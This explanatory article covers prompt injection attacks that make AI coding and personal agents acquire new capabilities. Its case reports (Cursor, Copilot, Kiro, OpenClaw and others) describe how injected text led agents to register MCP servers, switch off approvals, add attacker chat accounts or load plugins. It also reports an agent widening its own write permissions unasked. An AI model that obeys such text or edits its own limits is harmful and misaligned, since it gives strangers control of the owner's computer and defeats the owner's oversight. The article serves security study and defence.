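# Prompt injection that makes AI agents acquire new capabilities

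## What it means for injected text to give an agent a new capability

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read while working, and the software then does what the attacker wants. The term dates from 2022. An AI agent can send email, edit files and run programs, so an attacker can use these abilities against the agent's owner. Some injections also change the agent's own set-up, making it install an extension, connect to a new service or start taking orders from a new person, often through actions that its owner has allowed.

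### Model, harness, tools and permissions

An agent consists of a model and a harness. By itself, the model can only read and produce text. The harness is the software around it, which Anthropic defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* (2026) also includes memory of past interactions among the harness's functions.

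A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a command on the user's computer. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the cycle. The harness shows the model definitions of the available tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, the harness carries out the request, and the result can shape what the model does next. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write this as two equations:

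Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

In round i, the model M reads the context Cᵢ assembled by the harness and selects the tools to call, Tᵢ, from the set 𝒯. The harness executes them in the environment E (the computer and the services it can reach) and adds the output to the context. In this basic model, 𝒯 stays the same in every round, so it has no subscript. Real harnesses are less rigid; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can discover new skills while it runs. If a call in one round can add a tool to 𝒯, then text that the agent reads in round i can determine which tools exist in round i + 1.

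MCP servers and skills are two common ways of adding tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it. Before the protocol appeared in November 2024, linking M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations, as Li, Wu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). A skill takes less engineering, since it is a folder with a plain-language instruction file and sometimes scripts. The harness loads the full file only when the model picks that skill for a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

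The harness checks permissions before it executes a model's request. According to Anthropic, a rule in Claude Code can allow an action, forbid it, or make the harness ask the user for approval. If the harness asks, the user sees the command the agent wants to run and chooses yes, no, or yes without being asked again about similar commands. For a shell command, the last choice saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule also applies to later sessions in the same project. Because the harness enforces these rules, not the model, an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Users of recent versions see fewer approval prompts because interactive sessions now start by default in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

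The harness usually keeps all of this in files on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, one file that Claude Code maintains holds account details, the configuration of MCP servers and the user's decisions about which projects to trust. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) calls an agent's whole configuration, including its tool registry and permission policy, the "control plane", and notes that it is often stored in ordinary files. An agent whose job is editing files can therefore edit these too, unless the harness treats them differently. Claude Code has a separate rule in each mode for writes to the agent's own configuration, and a standing permission to edit files does not pre-approve those writes. In the mode that skips permission checks, they go through without a prompt.

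### Data and instructions in one stream

Earlier systems had the same problem. Telephone switches once received control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. A 1980s standard fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, as Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text entered in a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets a user's input as a command.

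A language model processes everything in its context the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that operation separates instructions from the material to work on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and wrote in December 2025 that nobody may ever fix the weakness completely. In the article's example, a recruiter uses an AI assistant to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the assistant to approve it, and the assistant obeys. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

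Developers have tried to restore the distinction through training. According to Li, Cui and colleagues, OpenAI labels each piece of the context with one of five roles, from the system message at the top to tool output at the bottom, and trains its models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict. Anthropic and Google have similar schemes. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but the model still generates its answer by prediction, so the chance does not fall to zero.

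David C advises judging a system by the worst harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A designer can work through the list of tools if it is fixed, but if the agent can extend itself, a list of its current tools understates the danger. Researchers disagree about whether the old principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs, covers agents that can extend themselves.

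### Misusing a tool and acquiring one

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction for the assistant. In a test scenario that Surapani and colleagues propose, the instruction is to forward the thread to an outside address. Forwarding the thread, or a file, would be tool misuse, because the assistant would be using a tool it already had for the attacker's purpose. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a corporate example in which a support ticket leads an agent to post a company's authentication tokens in a public comment thread. The agent uses its own service account and approved tools, and no settings change.

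The same email could instead tell the assistant to add the sender's chat account to the accounts allowed to command it. Nothing would leak that day, but a week later the sender could message the assistant directly, as the owner does, without any more hidden text. Researchers have demonstrated this sort of chat backdoor in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. This is capability acquisition, which means a change, lasting at least for the session, that lets the agent do something, reach something or be reached in a way it could not before.

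Both attacks can begin with the misuse of a tool the agent already has, such as a settings command, a file editor or a shell, because an agent uses its existing capabilities to acquire new ones. The attacks differ in the state of the agent afterwards. Once the malicious email is deleted, the assistant in the first case is the same as before, though the file is gone, while the assistant in the second case still has the stranger's account on its list.

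### Abilities, reach and checks

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, sort an agent's settings by what they control. They work with Dispach, a harness that gives every agent a tool for editing its own configuration. Some settings determine what the agent may do, some determine where it may act and who may reach it, and some control the checks on its behaviour. They mainly consider agents that change these settings while handling ordinary requests, but the same categories apply to changes that an attacker induces.

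An agent gains a capability when it enables a tool, loads a skill or registers an MCP server. Installing a software package can also give it new capabilities. Surapani and colleagues observe that a coding agent can do anything a package can do after installing it, and that a browser agent that adds an extension may get access to the cookies that keep its user logged in.

An agent's reach can widen outward, when a newly connected account or writable folder gives it more to act on, or inward, when an open network port or a new permitted sender gives other people a way to act on it. Dispach has an example of outward widening without an attacker. A user asked for a file in the home directory, and the agent, which had no right to write there, added the directory to its own list of writable locations. Hossain and Mahmud warn that inward widening can be circular. If an agent can edit the list of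 people who may message it, a message it is reading can persuade it to add more people.

A change that loosens a check may leave the agent's tools and connections the same, but actions that used to fail or wait for a person now run. For example, the harness might stop requiring approval for some type of action, remove a command from its list of forbidden ones, or let the agent write freely after reading an untrusted page.

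A single change can do more than one of these things. The protection that Hossain and Mahmud built for Dispach lets an agent enable tools but stops it from altering its limits. One of those tools is a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, so an agent that enables it can rewrite the configuration file directly. Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge that their guarantee covers only changes made through the configuration tool, and that anyone relying on it must withhold the shell. A new ability can therefore let an agent loosen a check one step later, and classifying changes by the setting that changed will sometimes miss this.

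### Permitted by design, or merely not blocked

Park writes that the agent in the support-ticket case stayed within the privileges its owner had given it. This wording can mean that the designers intended the action. Dispach's configuration tool was built to save changes without asking the user, so an instruction that reaches it can take effect without any flaw in the software.

It can also mean that an action went through when something should have stopped it. Park describes a widely used MCP server for PostgreSQL that was advertised as read-only. The image published on Docker Hub still contained a way around that restriction more than a year after the flaw was publicly disclosed. An agent that used the bypass would not have been refused, even though nobody had decided to grant it that access. The image disappeared from Docker Hub shortly after Park's team reported the flaw in January 2026.

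A developer can patch a bug without otherwise changing the product. But if the product was designed to allow the agent's action, the repair has to either remove something users like, such as being able to tell an agent to set up its own tools, or restore an approval step before it.

Some gaps are documented, which puts them somewhere between a bug and a permission. Anthropic tells users that a rule forbidding a shell command matches the command's usual form and can miss the same program when the agent invokes it differently. For limits that have to hold, it refers them to sandboxing, in which the operating system enforces the restriction. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also states that the protocol cannot enforce this. How much an agent may do without asking therefore depends on whoever built or configured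 its harness.

### Effects that outlast the injection

Injected text normally disappears from the context when the session ends, but a changed setting may persist. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US research organisation MITRE, covers changes to configuration files that outlast a single agent and affect every agent sharing the configuration. How far the effect spreads depends on where the harness stores the change. Li, Cui and colleagues distinguish material that applies to one session, to one project, or to everything a user does on the machine. The same new skill might disappear within the hour if it is stored in a temporary session folder, or appear in every future project if it is in the user's home directory.

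A lasting change can also help attacks unrelated to the original text. Surapani and colleagues call self-extending agents a moving target because the owner authorised one configuration, and the next call may come from another with materially different powers. They consider injection especially dangerous in such agents because it widens the authorisation boundary for every later action in the session. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes how an attacker can keep control of an agent through its altered configuration and have it fetch and execute further commands.

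The change is also harder to find afterwards. Someone reading the log might notice that a confidential file was forwarded to an unknown address, but a new server entry or an extra permitted sender is a valid line in the right format, much like the lines the owner has added. The effects may also be delayed. In the version of Dispach that Hossain and Mahmud measured, a change took effect only at the next start, so its first consequences could come well after the email or web page that caused it. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* recommends an audit trail that nobody can alter, a clear way to roll changes back, and an explicit notice when a change is waiting for a restart.

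Misusing the tools an agent already has can still do more harm in a short time than giving it a new capability. A rogue chat account, for example, does no damage until someone uses it. In Park's series, one agent uses its ordinary tools to encrypt every customer's email address in a database. An attacker who only wants a ransom has little need for lasting access.

### Boundary cases

A user who installs a malicious skill ends up with much the same agent as a user whose assistant installed it after reading a poisoned web page. In the first case, the attacker deceived a person, and the agent's inability to separate data from instructions played no part in the installation. Li, Wu and colleagues count at least 1,184 compromised skills in a single campaign on a major marketplace in February 2026, and they trace part of the danger to the lasting permissions a skill gets from one approval. Security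 lists generally class malicious skills as a supply-chain risk. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, lists that risk separately from tool misuse, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports, and OpenClaw's own threat model has separate entries for malicious skills and for tampering with configuration. It is harder to separate the two in practice because, as Li, Cui and colleagues note, OpenClaw can search public skill collections fairly autonomously. If something it read led it to choose a skill, the installation is capability acquisition, and so is any further change that an installed skill's instructions induce.

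MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tools already in the agent's environment that an attacker has altered, sometimes only by changing the wording that tells the model what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol specification says to treat such wording as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A poisoned description can carry injected text to the agent, but it doesn't add a tool. If the agent follows that text and leaks a file, it is misusing a tool, whereas registering another server would count as acquiring a capability. An attacker who rewrites the tool's code may well give the tool new functions, but does so without the agent's help.

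False memories are the hardest to classify. Many agents keep notes in files that the harness loads into every new session, and MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks that plant instructions or preferences there. These last as long as a changed setting does, but most of them affect only what the agent is inclined to do. An assistant with a planted preference for one supplier, for example, gains no new tool, connection or permitted sender. However, a memory that makes the agent fetch instructions from an attacker's web page at the start of each session does count as a new capability by the definition above, even though no setting has changed. The agent could always read web pages, but the attacker now has a lasting way to give it orders.

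## Case reports: coding agents that changed their own tools and settings

Coding agents are an obvious target for this kind of attack because they can often edit their own settings files. Between August 2025 and July 2026, security researchers published demonstrations in which a coding agent added an MCP server or loosened its own approval rules because of text it had read. They ran the attacks on their own machines and in most cases told the vendor before publishing.

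### CurXecute

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had over a million users in January 2025, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*. That summer, the security group Aim Labs found that a stranger's chat message could make the agent run a program on a developer's computer. Aim Labs named the flaw CurXecute, and *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) explains it.

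The developer has connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, through an ordinary MCP server so that the agent can read messages. The attacker posts a message in a public channel. When Cursor fetches it, the text leads the agent to "improve" the file that lists its MCP servers by adding an entry for a new one. The entry contains the command that starts the server, and Cursor ran that command as soon as the entry was saved to disk. Cursor presented the change as a suggestion that the developer could accept or reject, but it had already saved the file, so the command ran even if the developer rejected the change.

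Aim Labs chose a harmless command that only created an empty file. An attacker could have chosen anything the developer's account could run, and Abu mentions ransomware and data theft. The demonstration didn't produce a working server, so the agent gained no new tool in the usual sense. Registering a server was a way to start a program without anyone approving it, and several of the later cases used it the same way.

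According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Cursor let its agent write most files in the current project without approval. For files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings, Cursor asked the developer before the agent edited one but not before it created one. If a project had no MCP settings file yet, the agent could create one that included a new server without asking the developer. The rule protected existing files from damage, but it didn't account for the fact that a new settings file can take effect as soon as it exists.

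These two accounts differ in their details. Abu describes a change to the list in the developer's home directory and an approval step that came too late, while the CVE entry describes a missing file inside the project and no approval step. Cursor may well have had both faults. Its advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, describes what they share. In both, the agent writes the file, and adding a new MCP server causes code specified in that file to run.

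Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, Cursor merged a patch the next day, and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 1 August. Abu and SecurityWeek give version 1.3 as the release that fixed it, while the CVE entry and Tenable give 1.3.9. The first number probably refers to the release series for which Cursor had scheduled the patch. Version 1.3.9 is the more reliable answer because the CVE entry lists every version below it as affected.

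The severity scores also differ. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54135* lists an 8.6 from GitHub, which filed the CVE entry, and an 8.5 from NIST, the US standards institute. Both use CVSS, a standard that turns ratings, such as how difficult the attack is, into a number from 0 to 10. The two scores are based on the same ratings, for which the formula gives just over 8.45, and the standard rounds that up to 8.5. GitHub's extra tenth therefore doesn't reflect a different opinion of the flaw.

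A third score, the 9.8 in yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*, does come from different ratings. It is based on an easy attack that requires no account, whereas the other two scores are based on a difficult attack that requires some low level of access. The lower scores fit an attack through a Slack workspace where only members can post, and the higher one fits an attack through a public web page. The site credits its score to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, so NIST has probably rated the flaw more than once.

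NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw as both command injection and inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source. The second is an older term for something close to capability acquisition.

Cursor version 1.3.9 also fixed a related flaw, recorded in Tenable's *CVE-2025-54130*, in which the same gap between editing and creating files had let the agent create an editor settings file. In October 2025, GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, listed a new way around the protection. Cursor's check on sensitive files was case-sensitive, but some file systems are not, so an injection could still change the MCP settings in versions up to 1.6.23. Cursor fixed the check in version 1.7.

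Press coverage often pairs CurXecute with MCPoison, a Cursor flaw that Check Point Research reported nine days later. MCPoison needs no prompt injection because the attacker changes the settings directly, without the agent's help. Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so a malicious contributor to a shared project could change what an approved server ran without triggering a new approval request.

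### Copilot, Amp and Kiro in August 2025

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published flaws in AI coding tools throughout August 2025, at times one a day. In three cases, the agent rewrote settings that were supposed to constrain it.

The best-known case concerns GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs inside Microsoft's editor VS Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an agent that could write files in the project without approval, saving edits straight to disk instead of showing a preview. One project setting turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental but came with the standard version of the editor. Rehberger put an injection in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. The agent switched the setting on and then ran a shell command without asking. The command opened the calculator, a common harmless way to show that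 an attacker could run any program. In a further test, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote control server.

In this case, Copilot loosened a check but gained no new tool. Rehberger found that it could also add MCP servers or write task files for the editor to run.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported it, and the researcher Ari Marzouk seems to have found it in parallel. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix with its August security updates. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853 · Microsoft+1 · Visual Studio+1* (2025) lists 17.14.12 as the fixed version of Visual Studio 2022, a related Microsoft product, but lists no fixed version for Copilot.

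The Copilot flaw has a severity score of 7.8, lower than any of the scores for CurXecute. Raters classed the Copilot attack as local and requiring some user action, but classed CurXecute as a network attack requiring none. In both cases, outside text reaches an agent that a developer is using, so the difference in scores probably reflects how the raters applied the standard more than how dangerous the flaws are.

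Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept its settings outside the project folder. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the user's personal editor settings listed its MCP servers and the commands it could run without approval. Rehberger considers this a good place in general, because most agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could write outside it without asking. An injection in a code comment could make Amp add commands to the approved list or register a new MCP server, which Amp started immediately. Rehberger found the flaw in early July, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days. The public account appeared on 5 August, according to the chronology in Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. The account doesn't specify which version fixed the flaw and tells users to install the latest.

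Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Kiro, its own editor with a built-in agent, on 15 July 2025, and Rehberger reported two attacks on it the same day. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, the attacks again start from a comment in a source file. Kiro could write project files without approval, including the two that listed its trusted commands and its MCP servers. In one test, the agent marked every command as trusted and then opened the calculator. In the other, it added a server containing Rehberger's code, which ran as soon as the agent saved the file.

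AWS issued no CVE number. Its bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), dates the fix, version 0.1.42, to 1 August. The bulletin describes the attack as requiring local access, whereas Rehberger describes a remote attacker who controls something Kiro reads. Rehberger's published test used only a local source file, so at that point the remote route was a reasonable but untested inference.

The flaw affected both of Kiro's modes, Supervised and Autopilot. According to the bulletin, version 0.1.42 required a person to confirm these changes "when configured in Supervised mode", but AWS announced no such requirement for Autopilot.

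### One agent changing another's settings

By September 2025, some agents had restricted changes to their own settings. Willison (2025) reports that Rehberger then found a way around this restriction on computers with several coding agents, such as Copilot and Claude Code. A prompt injection can make one agent loosen another's settings, and the second agent, which no longer needs approval to act, can then loosen the first agent's settings. Rehberger wrote that this attack was possible with the tools and default settings of the time, and that vendors had done little about it.

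The attack was still possible six months later. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each generally refused to weaken its own settings but would rewrite the other's. Both products let an administrator set system-level limits that project settings cannot override. Kaplan points out that these limits are off by default and that someone has to set them up separately for each agent.

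This case is hard to classify by what an agent gains, because the agent that reads the injection may gain nothing, while another agent, which has read nothing suspicious, starts its next session with fewer checks. The owner would have to review both configurations to find the change.

### Kiro again, and Windsurf

In February 2026 two research teams reported problems with Kiro to AWS within nine days of each other. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes the attack that more closely resembles the 2025 case. Fishbein and Eran Segal of Kodem Security hid an injection in a web page that looked like ordinary software documentation. Kiro asked permission to fetch the page, and the user agreed. Kiro then rewrote the user's list of MCP servers without asking, reloaded the list and started the new server, which sent the computer's name, the user's name and the operating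 system to a test address every ten seconds. In some runs Kiro showed a warning and asked the user to approve the changed settings, but it reloaded them whatever the user answered, much as Cursor had done.

The attack worked on versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, long after the 2025 fix. Fishbein traces the flaw to this one file in the user's home directory, which Kiro left unprotected although it guarded other locations. The tests included Autopilot mode, the default for projects that the user has marked as trusted. The demonstration also confirms Rehberger's argument that a remote web page is enough. The setup somewhat favoured the attacker, though, because the user told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. Fishbein calls this request completely ordinary and expects a request for a summary to work too, but telling Kiro to follow the page's instructions gives the page more authority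 than asking for a summary would.

AWS replied on 3 April that its latest release contained the fix, but did not name the version. Fishbein and Segal checked version 0.11.130 and found the flaw gone. As of July, Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE number.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), from the security company Cymulate, showed in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that an injection could make Kiro's agent write a task file, which the editor would execute the next time someone opened the project. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), version 0.11 fixes the flaw. The editor runs the planted command and the agent's own tools do not change, but the case belongs with the others because the agent altered what its own software would do after the session ended. Kiro asked users only once whether they trusted a project folder, so it did not warn them about anything the agent wrote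 there afterwards.

Windsurf, another AI code editor, had a flaw much like CurXecute. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail*, malicious instructions in a web document could make version 1.9544.26 change its MCP settings and automatically register a new server, which would then run the attacker's commands. OX Security, which discovered the flaw, lists all versions as affected in its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and names no fixed version.

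### Permitted by design or missing a check

Almost every step in these attacks used a feature that worked as its developers intended. Agents write files, editors reload settings when they change, and harnesses start the MCP servers on their list. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Marzouk, one of the people who found the Copilot flaw, spent six months finding more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools that combine prompt injection with legitimate features. Of these, 24 have CVE numbers. Many of the flaws lead to data theft or code execution without the agent changing its own settings.

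The cases do differ in whether the developers had already tried to guard the setting that the agent changed.

| Case | Change | Why it went through | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CurXecute (July 2025) | New MCP server | Missing check: approval covered edits but not new files, or came too late | 1.3.9 |
| GitHub Copilot (June 2025) | Approvals switched off | Design: free writing in the project, including settings | August 2025 updates |
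| Amp (July 2025) | New MCP server or pre-approved commands | Design: free writing even outside the project | Unnamed version, July 2025 |
| Kiro (July 2025) | New MCP server or pre-approved commands | Design: free writing in the project, including settings | 0.1.42, in Supervised mode |
| One agent editing another (September 2025) | The other agent's approvals loosened | Missing check: protection covered only an agent's own settings | No single fix |
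| Kiro, MCP list (February 2026) | New MCP server | Missing check: one file left out, and a warning with no effect | By 0.11.130 |
| Kiro, task file (February 2026) | Command that runs when the project opens | Design: free writing in the project, including task files | 0.11 |
| Windsurf (2026) | New MCP server | No approval step; intention unclear | None named |

"Design" here means that the developers chose, for convenience, to let the agent write such files freely. It doesn't mean that they wanted a web page to be able to switch off approvals, and in each of these cases the vendor changed the product after receiving the report.

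OX Security found that an injection could also lead Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot to change their MCP settings, but these products asked the user at least once before allowing the edit. The vendors now count this approval as consent, even if the user does not know what the new settings contain, so Windsurf was the only product in this group to receive a CVE number.

The vendors' argument is reasonable because a product that lets people add servers has to rely on someone's approval. But approval protects users only if they can see which command they are allowing to run. Someone asked about a settings file in the middle of a long task may well agree because the request looks like part of the work.

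### What the patches closed

Most of the fixes with published details require a person to approve changes to particular files. Cursor extended its protection and later corrected the check on file names. Kiro 0.11 requires approval before the agent changes task files and other files that can trigger commands. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, VS Code now also requires approval before an agent changes a project's configuration. With these fixes, the agents can still write ordinary code without interruption, which is much of their appeal.

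A list of protected files helps only if it covers the files an attacker could use. In the clearest example, AWS fixed Kiro's MCP settings in August 2025, but an attacker could still change them by another route in February 2026. Moving settings out of the project helps only if the harness or the operating system stops the agent from writing to the new location. Rehberger had recommended that AWS keep the list of trusted commands in the user's profile, but Amp's settings were already there and the agent could still reach them, just as Kiro could reach its MCP list in the home directory.

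None of the patches stops the injection itself. The Stack reports that in a later test, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that developers still had to watch closely what the model does. Kaplan also warns that a better-worded injection may overcome an agent's refusal to weaken its own settings, and considers blocking the agent from writing to those settings more durable.

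### What a demonstration can establish

Each of these reports shows that one version of one product could make the change under conditions the researcher chose. That is reason enough for a vendor to act, because a single success lets the attacker run a program with the developer's privileges.

These case reports do not give an attack success rate. Fishbein writes that the Kiro attack worked "within one or two attempts", but also that the agent sometimes summarised the page and ignored the hidden text. Fishbein does not give the number of trials. Rehberger got an invisible version of the Copilot injection to work several times, but found that invisible text often makes an attack very unreliable and that models commonly refuse it. Researchers also have little reason to publish attacks that never worked, so a success rate cannot be calculated from published successes, however many there are.

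The reports also don't show how often criminals have tried these attacks. Tenable found no exploitation of CurXecute before its disclosure. In the CVE entries and MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Cursor or Copilot flaw. But CISA made both assessments in August 2025, within days of publication, when attackers had had little time to use the flaws and investigators had had even less time to notice any attacks.

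## Case reports: agents that opened a channel or connected a service

In another group of attacks, the agent changed who could reach it, whereas in most of the coding-agent cases it changed what it could run. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers described agents that gave a stranger chat access to their owner's computer, loaded a plugin that arrived by email, or exposed the machine they ran on to the internet. Much of this work concerns OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram.

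### The chat account that OpenClaw added

In February 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, showed that one document could make OpenClaw follow a stranger's instructions. Its *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an employee who has installed the agent on a work computer and runs it on a model such as GPT-5.2. The employee gives it tasks through the company's Slack and has connected it to the company's Google account so that it can read email, calendars and documents. Neither connection is unusual, and OpenClaw suggests the Google one early in its set-up.

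The researchers' document opened with ordinary business text and contained an injection further down. While processing it for a routine task, OpenClaw also created a new chat integration with a Telegram bot that the researchers controlled. The bot sent them a message when the integration was working. From then on, they could instruct the agent as the employee did, for instance by asking which files were on the desktop.

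Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't approve anything or follow a link. The agent still has to process the document, which it does in this scenario because the employee gave it a task.

According to Zenity, the attack needs no software vulnerability, because every step uses an intended feature of OpenClaw. The agent reads documents that other people wrote, sets up chat integrations, and obeys the accounts on its list. The attack works because nothing outside the model checks whether the employee asked for the new integration. OpenClaw put the document's text in the same context as the employee's instructions and relied on the model to tell them apart. In CurXecute, by contrast, Cursor's approval rule had a specific gap that the vendor could repair.

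Disconnecting Slack would not have ended the researchers' access, because they needed Slack and Google only to get the document to the agent. Once the agent had saved the Telegram integration, they could message the agent directly through Telegram, and an attacker could then remove the original integration without losing access. To shut them out, the owner would have to find and delete the Telegram integration. An employer who monitors Slack would probably not notice the intrusion, because the conversation takes place on a service the company doesn't manage.

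Zenity did not publish the injection or say how many attempts it took. It writes that changing the model would not materially change the outcome, but confirming that would take trials on several models.

The researchers later used the new channel to steal and delete files, make the agent keep fetching their instructions even if someone closed the channel, and install conventional remote-control malware on the computer.

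### A rewritten instruction file and an emailed plugin

Two other reports from the same month describe attacks with a similar result that did not add a chat account. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used a malicious web page. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page, it ran, without asking, a command that added instructions to a file in its workspace.

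OpenClaw copies that file into the model's instructions at the start of every session. By default, the agent also carries out the file's tasks every 30 minutes. The new entries were instructions to visit the researchers' server, look for further tasks and do them. In the demonstration, one such task made the agent send the researchers all the keys and access tokens its user had configured, which OpenClaw stored as plain text.

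In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet attacked an OpenClaw agent by email. An optional OpenClaw feature passes each new Gmail message to the agent automatically, so the owner doesn't have to open it or ask about it. The email led the agent to put a plugin in its workspace and restart OpenClaw, which then loaded the plugin. The plugin gave the researcher a remote command line with the user's privileges.

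The attack worked with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though each needed a different injection. According to veganmosfet, both models detect injections very reliably and refuse to run code that looks malicious. The plugin helped the attack because the model never inspected its contents. The agent only copied some files, which OpenClaw ran later.

This makes the plugin important even though OpenClaw's agent already had a shell and could in principle run any program the plugin could. The model's caution limited what the agent did with the shell, but code that OpenClaw loads by itself runs without the model's approval. An extension can therefore expand what an agent does in practice, even if the agent's permissions already covered everything the extension does.

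BrokenClaw clearly added a capability, because the agent's software contained new code afterwards. HiddenLayer's attack also counts as capability acquisition. It added only instructions, but they made the agent fetch commands from an attacker's server twice an hour. A smaller test by McCauley and colleagues does not count, because the injection only altered the agent's saved memories to make it write in capital letters in every later session.

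The two reports also recommend different repairs. McCauley and colleagues borrow a rule from operating-system security known as "write xor execute", under which a program cannot modify the instructions it is running. Under their version, an agent could not edit its skills, tools or standing instructions without the user's approval. veganmosfet asked for smaller changes, including turning off, by default, any plugin that does not come with OpenClaw, and no longer presenting email text to the model with the authority of a user's message. Later in February, OpenClaw made it harder for an email to imitate the labels that mark outside content as untrusted, but the attack still worked because the model followed the email's instructions anyway.

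### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

veganmosfet wrote to OpenClaw's author on 6 February 2026, but also stressed that the software had behaved "as expected, designed and documented". The installer warns users about the risks, and the project's security policy put prompt injection out of scope.

The policy had changed little by September. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project closes a report without action if it describes only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. The document also describes running commands without approval, the default, as an intentional choice and not a vulnerability by itself. However, OpenClaw's security programme page lists injections in emails and documents among the documented attacks on agents, and adds that "Nothing is out of scope". That sentence comes just before a list of software components,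 so it may mean only that the programme covers all of them, but a researcher deciding whether to report an attack could easily read it more broadly.

Under this policy, whether a change to an agent's settings counts as a vulnerability can depend on whether the developers had tried to prevent it. OpenClaw guarded the tool that agents used to edit their configuration, and in spring 2026 it issued two advisories about gaps in that guard. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), from 25 April, describes a list of protected settings that omitted plugins, MCP servers and the sandbox, among others, so a prompt-injected model could save changes to them. OpenClaw rated the problem medium severity and extended the list in version 2026.4.20.

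The longer list was still incomplete. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May and rated high, explains that OpenClaw had gained new settings faster than its developers had added them to the list. Version 2026.4.23 instead lists the few settings an agent may change and rejects all other changes, so any setting the developers overlook is protected. Adding a chat integration is not a permitted change, so from this version on an agent could no longer do it through the configuration tool.

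Some flaws let strangers command OpenClaw without prompt injection. The Hacker News reports that five OpenClaw chat extensions identified permitted senders by display name, which people can change. Someone who took a permitted user's name could get onto the list of permitted senders and steer the agent. OpenClaw patched all five extensions. As in Zenity's case, an outsider could end up on the list of people the agent obeys, but here the cause was a programming error, and the project treated it as a bug.

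OpenClaw has since changed how agents alter their own set-up twice. According to its August 2026 documentation, an ordinary agent could ask a separate system agent to make a lasting change, but a person had to approve the request in the operator's interface, and a "yes" in the chat did not count. By October, OpenClaw had loosened this rule. According to its *Tool and agent permissions*, agents have full access by default and can have permitted changes made without an approval prompt. Only agents in restricted sessions need a person's consent. On a default installation, the model's own judgement is therefore again the main defence against an injected request for such a change.

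The shell is a further problem because an agent with full access could probably use it to edit the configuration file directly, as in Dispach. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* defines full access as unrestricted use of the file system, with nobody reviewing commands. In one stricter mode, a person reviews any command that is not on an approved list. In another, a second model reviews these commands and can refer the decision to a person.

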